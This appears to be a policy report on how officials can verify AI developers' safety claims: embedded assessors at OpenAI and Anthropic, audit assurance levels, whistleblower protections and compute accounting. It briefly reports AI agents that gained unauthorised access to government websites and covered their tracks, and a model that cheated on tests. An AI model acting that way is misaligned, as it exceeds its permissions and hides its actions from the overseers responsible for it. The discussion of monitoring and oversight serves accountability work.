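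| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain the effect | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Payment | METR takes none | OpenAI pays Apollo | OpenAI pays Goodfire. METR and Transluce take no fee but may accept computing credits |

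Anthropic's exclusions could significantly limit what METR learns. An investigation led by the company's lawyers might be legally privileged, so METR might not see the frankest account of an incident. Without customer data, METR also could not have checked Amodei's assurance about how the American military had used Claude. The architecture exclusion is less clear. CNA describes architecture as off limits, while UA.News says Anthropic can remove it from a publication. If METR can see the architecture but not describe it, the public still benefits from METR's judgement of it.

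OpenAI's terms disappointed many people who remembered Altman's pledge. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

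Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the voluntary effort but agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. This seems right, because the assessors had only approved contacts and documents and no access to the company's messages, which would be unusual for an employee.

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that, under this arrangement, the committee that oversees safety for the OpenAI Foundation's board will have access to complete reports and can talk to the assessors directly. The committee will therefore rely less on the chief executive for information than the directors did with Microsoft's test in India.

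### What Apollo can publish from conversations with staff

Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests, including attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

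OpenAI's staff know things about all four that aren't written down. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Follow-up on confidential information also has to go through the company.

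Apollo cannot publish information based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report this and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that nobody monitored a model OpenAI's staff were using for one week in October. Apollo can ask OpenAI for a written attestation that the monitoring was off that week, and publish the fact if OpenAI signs. It can also look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds without a signature. If the records are inconclusive and OpenAI won't sign, Apollo can disclose the refusal but not what the engineer said.

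The rule has advantages. The engineer might be wrong, perhaps because another team was running a second monitor, and asking for a signature makes somebody at OpenAI check. A signature also turns a remark in a corridor into a company statement, which California's rule on false statements might cover.

But a refusal is hard to interpret. OpenAI might refuse to answer because the engineer is right, because he is wrong, or because nobody can establish what happened that week. As with Dye's managers, readers should be more suspicious if the company could easily have looked up the answer. Readers would learn more if Apollo published the question along with the refusal, although OpenAI might object that the question reveals confidential information.

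Apollo's rule also gives the company early warning, because asking for an attestation tells OpenAI what Apollo has heard. If only a few people knew the fact, OpenAI can probably guess who mentioned it. An engineer who has noticed an odd job on another team's cluster is unlikely to be on a list of approved contacts about subversion, so he would have to let his employer know before speaking to Apollo.

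### Which parts of a company the assessors can reach

METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It will sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, and records from OpenAI's monitoring for misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. It has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, focused on its monitoring systems.

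The largest run is a sensible place to start because it probably involves one of OpenAI's most capable models. But METR may have to take OpenAI's word that no other run is larger. If another team had a bigger run on a rented cluster, METR could assess its assigned run perfectly and never learn of the other one.

Apollo's task has a similar limit. Apollo will examine only agreed models and periods, although the claim that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use" sounds as if it covers every model and every team. An official reading Apollo's report should look for a list of those models and dates. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess, which should help.

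The assessors probably see very little of what happens outside OpenAI. The company describes their access as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. These might contain evidence of what a contractor like Irregular did with a model, but only if OpenAI had recorded it. The assessors would not see a copy of a model that Microsoft runs under its own contract, or a job on a host's cluster that never reached OpenAI's records. They would also miss the work of an affiliate with its own engineers, unless that work appeared in the same systems.

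METR's wider access at Anthropic has the same kind of limit, because Anthropic modelled it on the access its own risk assessment teams have. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. That would be a great improvement on written questionnaires, but if the company doesn't know what is running on a host's chips, an evaluator who knows only as much as the company won't know either.

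In the earlier example of imaginary companies, 73 of the 973 signatures were false, 70 because the signer didn't know about the undeclared activity and 3 because she lied. Suppose METR joined every company and had an independent 40% chance of finding and reporting any undeclared activity. About 44 false signatures would remain, and the chance of undeclared activity after a signature would fall from 7.5% to 4.6%. But if METR could see only what the signer could, it would catch the 3 lies and none of the 70 honest mistakes, and the chance would fall only to 7.2%.

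An official should therefore ask for an embedded assessor to have access to information that the company's own safety staff lack, such as a host's rental records. Evaluators don't usually look for undeclared activity. OpenAI writes that the claims they test typically concern what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, or how it compares with other models. An assessor could test all three kinds of claim for every model it was shown without checking whether the company had others.

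### How much honesty an audit assumes

Miles Brundage, the first author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims, published *Frontier AI Auditing* with a new group of colleagues in January 2026. The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" because an audit that would satisfy a trusting customer might be useless to a rival government. The levels differ in how much the auditors see, how long they have access, and how much they have to trust the company.

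Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. At levels 2 and 3, they get progressively deeper access and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, they verify the company's claims continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

Suppose an official wants to know whether a company has undeclared training runs. A level 1 auditor could confirm that the declared runs match their descriptions, provided the company answers honestly. A level 2 auditor might compare the company's answers with its internal registers and interview staff. This could reveal a run that someone had carelessly left out, but the auditor would still be relying on the company to produce all its registers. A level 3 auditor with the right to choose which sites and records to inspect would have a reasonable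 chance of finding a run that one team was hiding from management.

Only a level 4 audit would support a claim that a company determined to mislead had disclosed all its teams and computing power. The auditor would have to allow for a secret cluster, and so would need evidence outside the company's control, such as hosts' records, power measurements or reports from the chips. Nobody has yet run such an audit on an AI company.

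METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were probably close to level 1. METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks more like level 2, since METR can examine internal records and talk to staff, but Anthropic still controls the systems METR searches. Apollo's pilot is harder to place because six people will have four months' access to training records that few outsiders have seen, but OpenAI has to agree to each model, period and question.

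Lower-level audits are still useful, because an auditor who assumes good faith can find many honest mistakes. But a representative might cite a level 1 audit to support a level 4 claim. OpenAI can truthfully say "METR has assessed our models", but that provides no evidence about models METR never saw.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that the companies choose their own assessors. Gyges argues that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only such authority there as Anthropic can revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

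METR can reply that it takes no payment for its assessments, so it would lose no fee if Anthropic ended the arrangement. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need AI companies' money. It has also published findings that companies might have preferred to keep private, such as how often Sol cheated.

Access is a problem as well as money. METR studies the most advanced models, and only the companies can give it access to them before release. An assessor who expects to need that access next year has a reason to be tactful now, even if nobody mentions it.

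The commercial ties are closer at OpenAI, which pays Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an official should probably treat its work as help with engineering. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves individual members of the research teams.

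A regulator could solve part of this by assigning assessors itself, but in Illinois developers hire their own auditors. Until a regulator assigns them, it would help if companies promised not to remove an assessor before an agreed term ends, and if assessors disclosed every time a company rejected a team member.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of examined process. He would rather have METR's six people than none, but expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up.

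Assessors who can sample at random don't need to read everything. Suppose a company's register lists 1,000 jobs, 10 of which broke its safety rules. Assessors who examine 300 jobs chosen at random have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If only one job broke the rules, the chance of finding it is 30%. If that job isn't on the register, sampling the register won't find it, however many assessors there are. Six people might therefore be enough to judge whether a company usually follows its rules, but not to rule out a single exception.

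Assessors can also check more if they have more time. Apollo's six researchers will together have about 500 working days over four months, while the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack together had at most 18 on site. AI agents can read far more than people can, but Greenblatt's experience suggests that someone still has to check their work. Longer assessments also require the company's own staff to spend more time supporting them.

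Companies worry most that giving assessors access could expose secrets. Some of what an assessor sees could help a competitor or an attacker, and the information a company most wants to protect can be what an assessor needs to judge a risk. Attackers have already targeted one assessor, METR, which disclosed in August 2026 that they had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident.

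Assessors can reduce the risk by working on the company's own equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, and by publishing their conclusions without the secrets behind them. Readers then have to trust that the redactions protect secrets and not the company's reputation. METR (2026) tried to address this problem in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, which other readers couldn't see, and METR judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

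An official may need to see the evidence as well as the conclusions. A government could ask for the same full reports and direct conversations that OpenAI's safety committee gets, and keep them confidential, as California does with companies' risk summaries.

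## What employees can report

A company can leave a training run out of the records that its safety lead and embedded assessors see, but people still have to install the chips, arrange the electricity, approve the invoices and restart the job when it crashes. These people don't depend on the safety lead for what they know, so they can catch her honest mistakes as well as her lies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protections among four ways to verify developers' claims, because such protections let employees "credibly attest" to what their employers say. Staff could therefore also confirm a certification that is true.

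### The chance that somebody speaks up

Suppose $n$ people know about an undeclared run, and each independently has a chance $q$ of reporting it to an official. The chance of at least one report is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 1%, the chance that at least one person reports the project is 18% when 20 people know about it and 87% when 200 do. On these assumptions, a large project is hard to hide even if 99 people in 100 would keep quiet.

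The assumption that employees act independently is weak, because colleagues share managers, contracts and rumours, and most own shares in the same company. Suppose that at nine companies in ten nobody would report, and at the tenth each person has a 10% chance of doing so. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance of at least one report is 9% with 20 people and only 10% with 200. Google's Dragonfly project stayed secret for more than 18 months even though a few hundred employees knew about it.

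People also can't report a certification as false if they have never heard of it. An official could easily fix this by requiring the company to send each certification to all its staff and to the contractors and hosts who work on its clusters.

Officials can also interview employees instead of waiting for them to come forward. If 50 of a company's 1,000 engineers know about a run and an inspector interviews 30 engineers chosen at random, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 30 knows about it. That engineer might lie, but many people who would never contact a regulator would hesitate to lie to one.

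### Evidence from fraud cases

The closest evidence on how often insiders expose their employers comes from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with exposing 17% of cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

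Money seems to have encouraged employees to speak up. In health care, where someone who exposes fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of cases, against 14% in other industries. But of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that after speaking up they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

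The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects a different sample by asking its members about cases they have investigated. Tips uncovered 43% of the 1,921 cases in its report *Occupational Fraud 2024*. Just over half of the tips came from employees, so employee tips uncovered a little over a fifth of all cases, not far from the 17% that Dyck and colleagues found.

Both samples contain only discovered frauds, so neither can be used to estimate how likely insiders are to expose a given fraud. The examiners' cases are also mostly thefts by employees from their own employer, who would welcome a tip, unlike the executives behind an undeclared training run. And fraud is a familiar crime, whereas training a large model without telling anyone may be legal. A signed certification would help because an employee could then report a specific false statement instead of a general worry.

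Some reports will be wrong. For example, an employee who misunderstood OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 could have reported a smaller run as a broken promise. In the earlier example of imaginary companies, 973 safety leads signed and 73 of the signatures were false. Suppose staff report half of those 73 cases, and someone makes a mistaken report at 5% of the 900 innocent companies. The official then receives about 37 correct reports and 45 mistaken ones. A report raises the chance that a company has undeclared activity from 7.5% to about 45%, which justifies an inspection but does not prove a violation. If no report arrives, the chance falls to about 4%. Reports that name a cluster and a date are the most useful, since the official can check them against the host's records.

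### Protections for AI workers

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The Egyptian newspaper Al-Wafd, relaying Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI told former staff it would not cancel shares they had earned, and released them from the promise unless it bound both sides. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause that put the shares at risk. If so, he could have sincerely assured an official that departing employees were free to speak while the company's exit papers threatened them with large losses.

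In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signatories weren't yet illegal.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company has broken this law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

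SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This could matter a great deal in cases like that of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case.

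SB 53's protection is weak mainly because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover the accountant who pays for an unlisted cluster or the contractor who wires it, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a breach of the law. SB 53 therefore mainly protects people who work close to the safety lead and probably see much the same things as she does.

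A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which works only if no senator objects. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. An undeclared run doesn't clearly fall under any of these unless federal law requires companies to declare it. The bill also offers no reward, although the health care cases suggest that rewards increase reporting.

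Companies also have their own whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that, of the companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its policy in full. A published policy at least lets outsiders check whom employees may talk to. That question became the subject of a bitter dispute at OpenAI in 2026.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling "sensitive information", partly in work that involved an outside evaluation organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety.

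The fullest account of the events before the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

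Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says he shared a proposal with Greenblatt only after removing company secrets and getting permission to discuss it with him.

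Wang said she was dismissed for a different reason, repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. The researchers also said in their open letter that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

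OpenAI disputes much of this. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not specify what the researchers had done.

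The sequence of events fits both OpenAI's account and the researchers'. A real leak came first, but the researchers had also spent months pressing OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable and to give METR more access. Perhaps one of them broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee. OpenAI knows its own reasons, so its silence about them is somewhat suspicious. But employers often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal, as Mowshowitz acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

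SB 53 might not have helped the three even if their account is right. The law does not list METR among those a protected employee can report to, so dismissing someone for talking to METR may not violate it. Dismissing someone for warning a superior about a specific and substantial danger might violate it.

The effect on other staff depends on what they believe happened. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If the dismissals lowered each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 0.2%, the chance that at least one of 200 people reports would fall from 87% to 33%. The researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, but Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. Publishing the rules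 would be stronger evidence that it did.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that the letter also cites The New York Times as saying that two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

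If the newspaper's account is right, the employees did what a safety lead would want, but it made no difference, at least until a journalist heard about it. An official could ask a representative to certify a list of every safety warning staff submitted in the past quarter and what the company did about each. Employees who saw the list could tell whether their own warnings were missing.

### Secret projects and automated work

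A company that wants to hide a project can choose who knows about it. If managers limit the project to 20 people chosen for their loyalty and keep them away from other teams, the chance of a report is at most 18% in the first example, and probably lower because loyal employees are less likely to report.

Confidentiality rules can also prevent staff from reporting what an official needs to know. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking the internal design of its models, and Anthropic tells its staff not to share model architectures even with METR. Both companies have a good commercial reason to keep designs secret. But the researchers' safety concern was that some new architectures could let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps, and an employee can't explain that danger without describing the architecture. Talking to an outside assessor may not get the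 information out either, because Apollo is limited in what it can publish from conversations with staff. A government office that can receive trade secrets and keep them confidential is a better place for such a report.

Automation may reduce the number of people who have anything to report. If AI agents write the code, launch the jobs and check the results, a project that once needed 200 people might need 20, or five. If each of five people has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is about 5%. Electricians and accountants would still know that a cluster exists, but they are the least likely to know what it is computing.

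The agents are poor substitutes for human witnesses. The Straits Times reports that, according to the firm Asymmetric Security, OpenAI's agents covered their tracks after gaining unauthorised access to government websites. Their written reasoning has been more useful, and OpenAI's researchers relied on it when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. A 2025 paper led by Balesni and Korbak had argued that companies should preserve this kind of record. If companies adopt designs that produce less written reasoning, they will lose some of the evidence of what their agents did just as fewer people are around to notice. A regulator could partly make up for this by requiring a named employee to approve every job above a certain size, so that at least one person could answer questions about it.

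## Technical tests of how computing power is used

A named employee can answer only for the jobs that somebody submits for approval. If a job skips that step or runs on an undisclosed cluster, the best remaining evidence may be physical, because the chips still draw power, exchange data and take time to finish their work. Several groups of researchers have worked out how inspectors could use these traces to check declarations about computing, mostly for treaties between rival governments.

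### Four checks

The most detailed framework comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND that has not yet gone through peer review. Inspectors who want full assurance have to confirm four things:

- The company really did the work it declared, in the way it described.
- That work has the required properties. For example, a model stayed below an agreed size or passed a safety test.
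- The clusters that the inspectors know about have no undeclared uses.
- The company has no large clusters that the inspectors don't know about.

The first two points concern whether a declaration is correct, and the last two whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four points. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

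A company determined to hide something can target the weakest check, so the scheme's chance of catching it is about the same as that check's. If inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing a false declaration but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden cluster, their chance of catching such a company is close to 10%, and better checks on its declarations barely change that. Improving any of the four checks will catch more honest omissions, however, because nobody has chosen where those occur.

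Inspectors can confirm that a company trained a particular model on particular data by examining only that training job. Confirming that no other team is training a larger model takes more checks, because inspectors also have to rule out undeclared jobs and undeclared clusters.

The framework is meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days at most and applied to certain uses of certain models, so these methods would have been a poor way to verify it.

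### Compute accounting, step by step

Suppose a company declares one cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, and an official wants to know what ran on it over the past 30 days.

1. **Count the chips.** Inspectors compare the company's inventory with the machines in the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could start doing this immediately, and could install cameras to make sure that chips don't leave. Over 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours.
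2. **Collect the declarations.** The company lists every job, with its code, its data and the chips it used. A register like OpenAI's Control Room would supply part of this list.
3. **Re-run a random sample.** Developers save copies of a model as it trains. Inspectors pick two neighbouring copies, start from the earlier one, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they arrive at something very close to the later one. For a model in use, they feed it a sample of recorded inputs and compare the outputs.
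4. **Add up the verified work.** Inspectors calculate how many operations the declared jobs needed, and how many chip-hours that should have taken.
5. **Judge the remainder.** They compare the result with the 72 million chip-hours available.

If 1% of the declared segments are false and re-running a false segment always exposes it, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, because $1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$. If re-runs expose only half of the false segments tested, the chance falls to 78%. Even when inspectors can reproduce a result, they also need to know that the company's chips really produced it. Baker and colleagues list extra tests for this, such as checking whether each saved copy of the model has memorized its most recent training data, but they don't know yet which tests would be enough.

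An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion operations per second in a number format common in AI training. Real jobs keep chips waiting for data, so suppose the company gets 40% of that speed. The cluster then does about

$$100{,}000 \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 1.0\times10^{26}$$

operations in 30 days, which is roughly California's threshold for a frontier model. If the verified jobs account for 95% of this, about $5\times10^{24}$ operations are unexplained. That is about a quarter of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

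The table shows how quickly unexplained work could add up to a model above the legal thresholds.

| Unexplained share of the cluster | Operations in 30 days | Time to reach the EU's threshold ($10^{25}$) | Time to reach California's threshold ($10^{26}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.0\times10^{24}$ | 10 months | 8 years |
| 5% | $5.1\times10^{24}$ | 2 months | 20 months |
| 20% | $2.1\times10^{25}$ | 15 days | 5 months |

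An official can therefore ignore a remainder of 1% for most purposes, unless it persists for many months. They could accept 5% for one month but should ask about it if it recurs. The tolerable share will shrink as developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

Compute accounting covers only the chips counted in the first step. Suppose the company has an affiliate with 20,000 undeclared H100s in another building. Those chips do about $2\times10^{25}$ operations a month, the same as a fifth of the declared cluster. No official would accept a remainder of 20% in the declared cluster's accounts, but those accounts can balance perfectly every month without including the affiliate's chips.

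### Why honest accounts may not balance

The calculation depends heavily on the 40% figure. If the chips ran at 38%, the verified jobs would account for all 72 million chip-hours and the 5% remainder would disappear. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and how well engineers have written the code.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume a company uses its chips very efficiently, which leaves little room for hidden work. But this assumption can make an honest company look guilty. If inspectors assume 50% efficiency and the company achieves only 40%, its declared work will account for only 80% of its chip-hours, even if it has declared everything. Inspectors could reduce this problem by basing their assumption on the efficiency that similar jobs achieve in practice. They could also help the company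 run its jobs more efficiently, which would save it money.

Another approach is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. But chips often repeat calculations during training, because repeating one can be quicker than storing and retrieving its result. These repeats use electricity but aren't counted when the number of operations is calculated from the model's design. If a quarter of the operations are repeats, a job that needed $1.0\times10^{26}$ operations will appear from its electricity use to have taken about $1.3\times10^{26}$, and an honest company will seem to have a quarter of its work unexplained.

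This objection is serious for training but much less so for inference, where chips don't normally repeat work. For training, inspectors and the company could agree in advance on a maximum ratio of repeats. They could also ban repeats altogether, but Baker and colleagues expect that a ban would make training substantially less efficient.

Inspectors could also match each stretch of activity to a declared job, rather than relying on totals alone. A job has a characteristic pattern of power use and data movement, which inspectors could predict by modelling the job or running it on similar chips. Small differences from the prediction are normal. When Meta trained Llama 3, for example, the speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day because temperature affects how fast the chips run.

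A 5% remainder is stronger grounds for suspicion when the estimate is more precise. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true figure. With a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, fewer than 1 in 100 innocent companies would show an apparent remainder of 5% or more, or about 6 of the 900 in the earlier example. With a standard deviation of 5 points, about 1 in 6 would, raising the number of false alarms to about 143.

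*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted online, notes that a mismatch alone doesn't show whether someone cheated, a cosmic ray changed a number or the inspectors' software made a mistake. It recommends testing a system for typical false alarms before using it, and agreeing on how an investigation will proceed. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, and only if that fails moving on to a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties.

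### What a chip can sign

Some chips can produce a hardware attestation, a signed report about the code they are running. Attestation is part of confidential computing, a set of protections that keep code and data encrypted in a protected area while a chip works on them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, explains that attestation can show that nobody has tampered with the code and that the chip has loaded the expected model. An official could use attestation to confirm that the model serving customers is the one that outside assessors tested.

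The same protections could help check a model's properties. An assessor could run a secret test on a company's secret model without either side seeing the other's material. But the result depends on the quality of the test, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage.

Anyone relying on a hardware attestation has to trust the firm that designed and made the chip, including how it manages its signing keys. This is a major weakness in a dispute between rival governments, but it may be acceptable to an official checking an AI company's claims, since the chip maker is usually a separate firm. The technology also has flaws. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and its competitor AMD's security technologies of this type.

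Hardware attestation is also hardest to use for the largest models, which matter most. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, noted that the versions then available for AI chips didn't support jobs shared between several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. *AViD Workshop 2026* still described typical versions as unsuitable for training or running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

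Baker and colleagues propose that chips also sign workload receipts for finished work. A receipt would confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that it produced a particular answer. This would make it much easier to check that a company has described its declared jobs accurately. Receipts could also show that no jobs are missing from the list, but only if a chip could not work without issuing one and the company could not discard any. Baker and colleagues outline how permanent controls on a chip's basic software might guarantee both conditions.

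Petrie and colleagues have a more ambitious plan, which is to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that would monitor everything going in and out. These second processors could combine their records into one signed statement, for example that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number. They could even confirm that nobody had ever trained a model above a certain size on a particular set of chips. That is very close to what an official wants from a safety lead, but it would cover only the chips in that set, not an affiliate's ordinary chips.

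Zero-knowledge proofs would rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. A company could prove that a specific model had produced a specific output without revealing the model's weights. Some researchers want to extend the method to prove how much computing went into training. A proof would cover only the work that the company chose to prove, so inspectors would still need a figure for the company's total computing use to compare it with.

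### Recording traffic and measuring power

Devices outside the chips avoid some of these problems because inspectors can add them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a system that records all the data entering and leaving a data centre with 100,000 or more chips. The device turns each batch of data into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the company keeps the data.

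Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the company has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If it has altered the data, the hashes won't match. The facility can also re-run the declared jobs and check that they produce the recorded outputs. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting a company that misreported 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there is.

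The system would provide good evidence that the outputs leaving a data centre came from declared work. It would not directly show what the chips inside were doing, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend separate checks on how heavily the company uses those chips. They also assume that inspectors physically monitor every other route out of the building. Hidden clusters are "fully outside of the scope" of their work.

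A tamper-proof record might also help investigators after an incident like the one involving the Medicare portal, because they could be confident that nobody had changed the logs. It would probably not have helped OpenAI discover that incident sooner, because the company already had more logs than it could read.

Power measurements reveal less, which is partly an advantage because they also expose fewer secrets. A meter can show that a cluster is busy, and the pattern of its power use may help distinguish training from serving customers. Baker and colleagues consider this classification too coarse to complete any of the four checks by itself.

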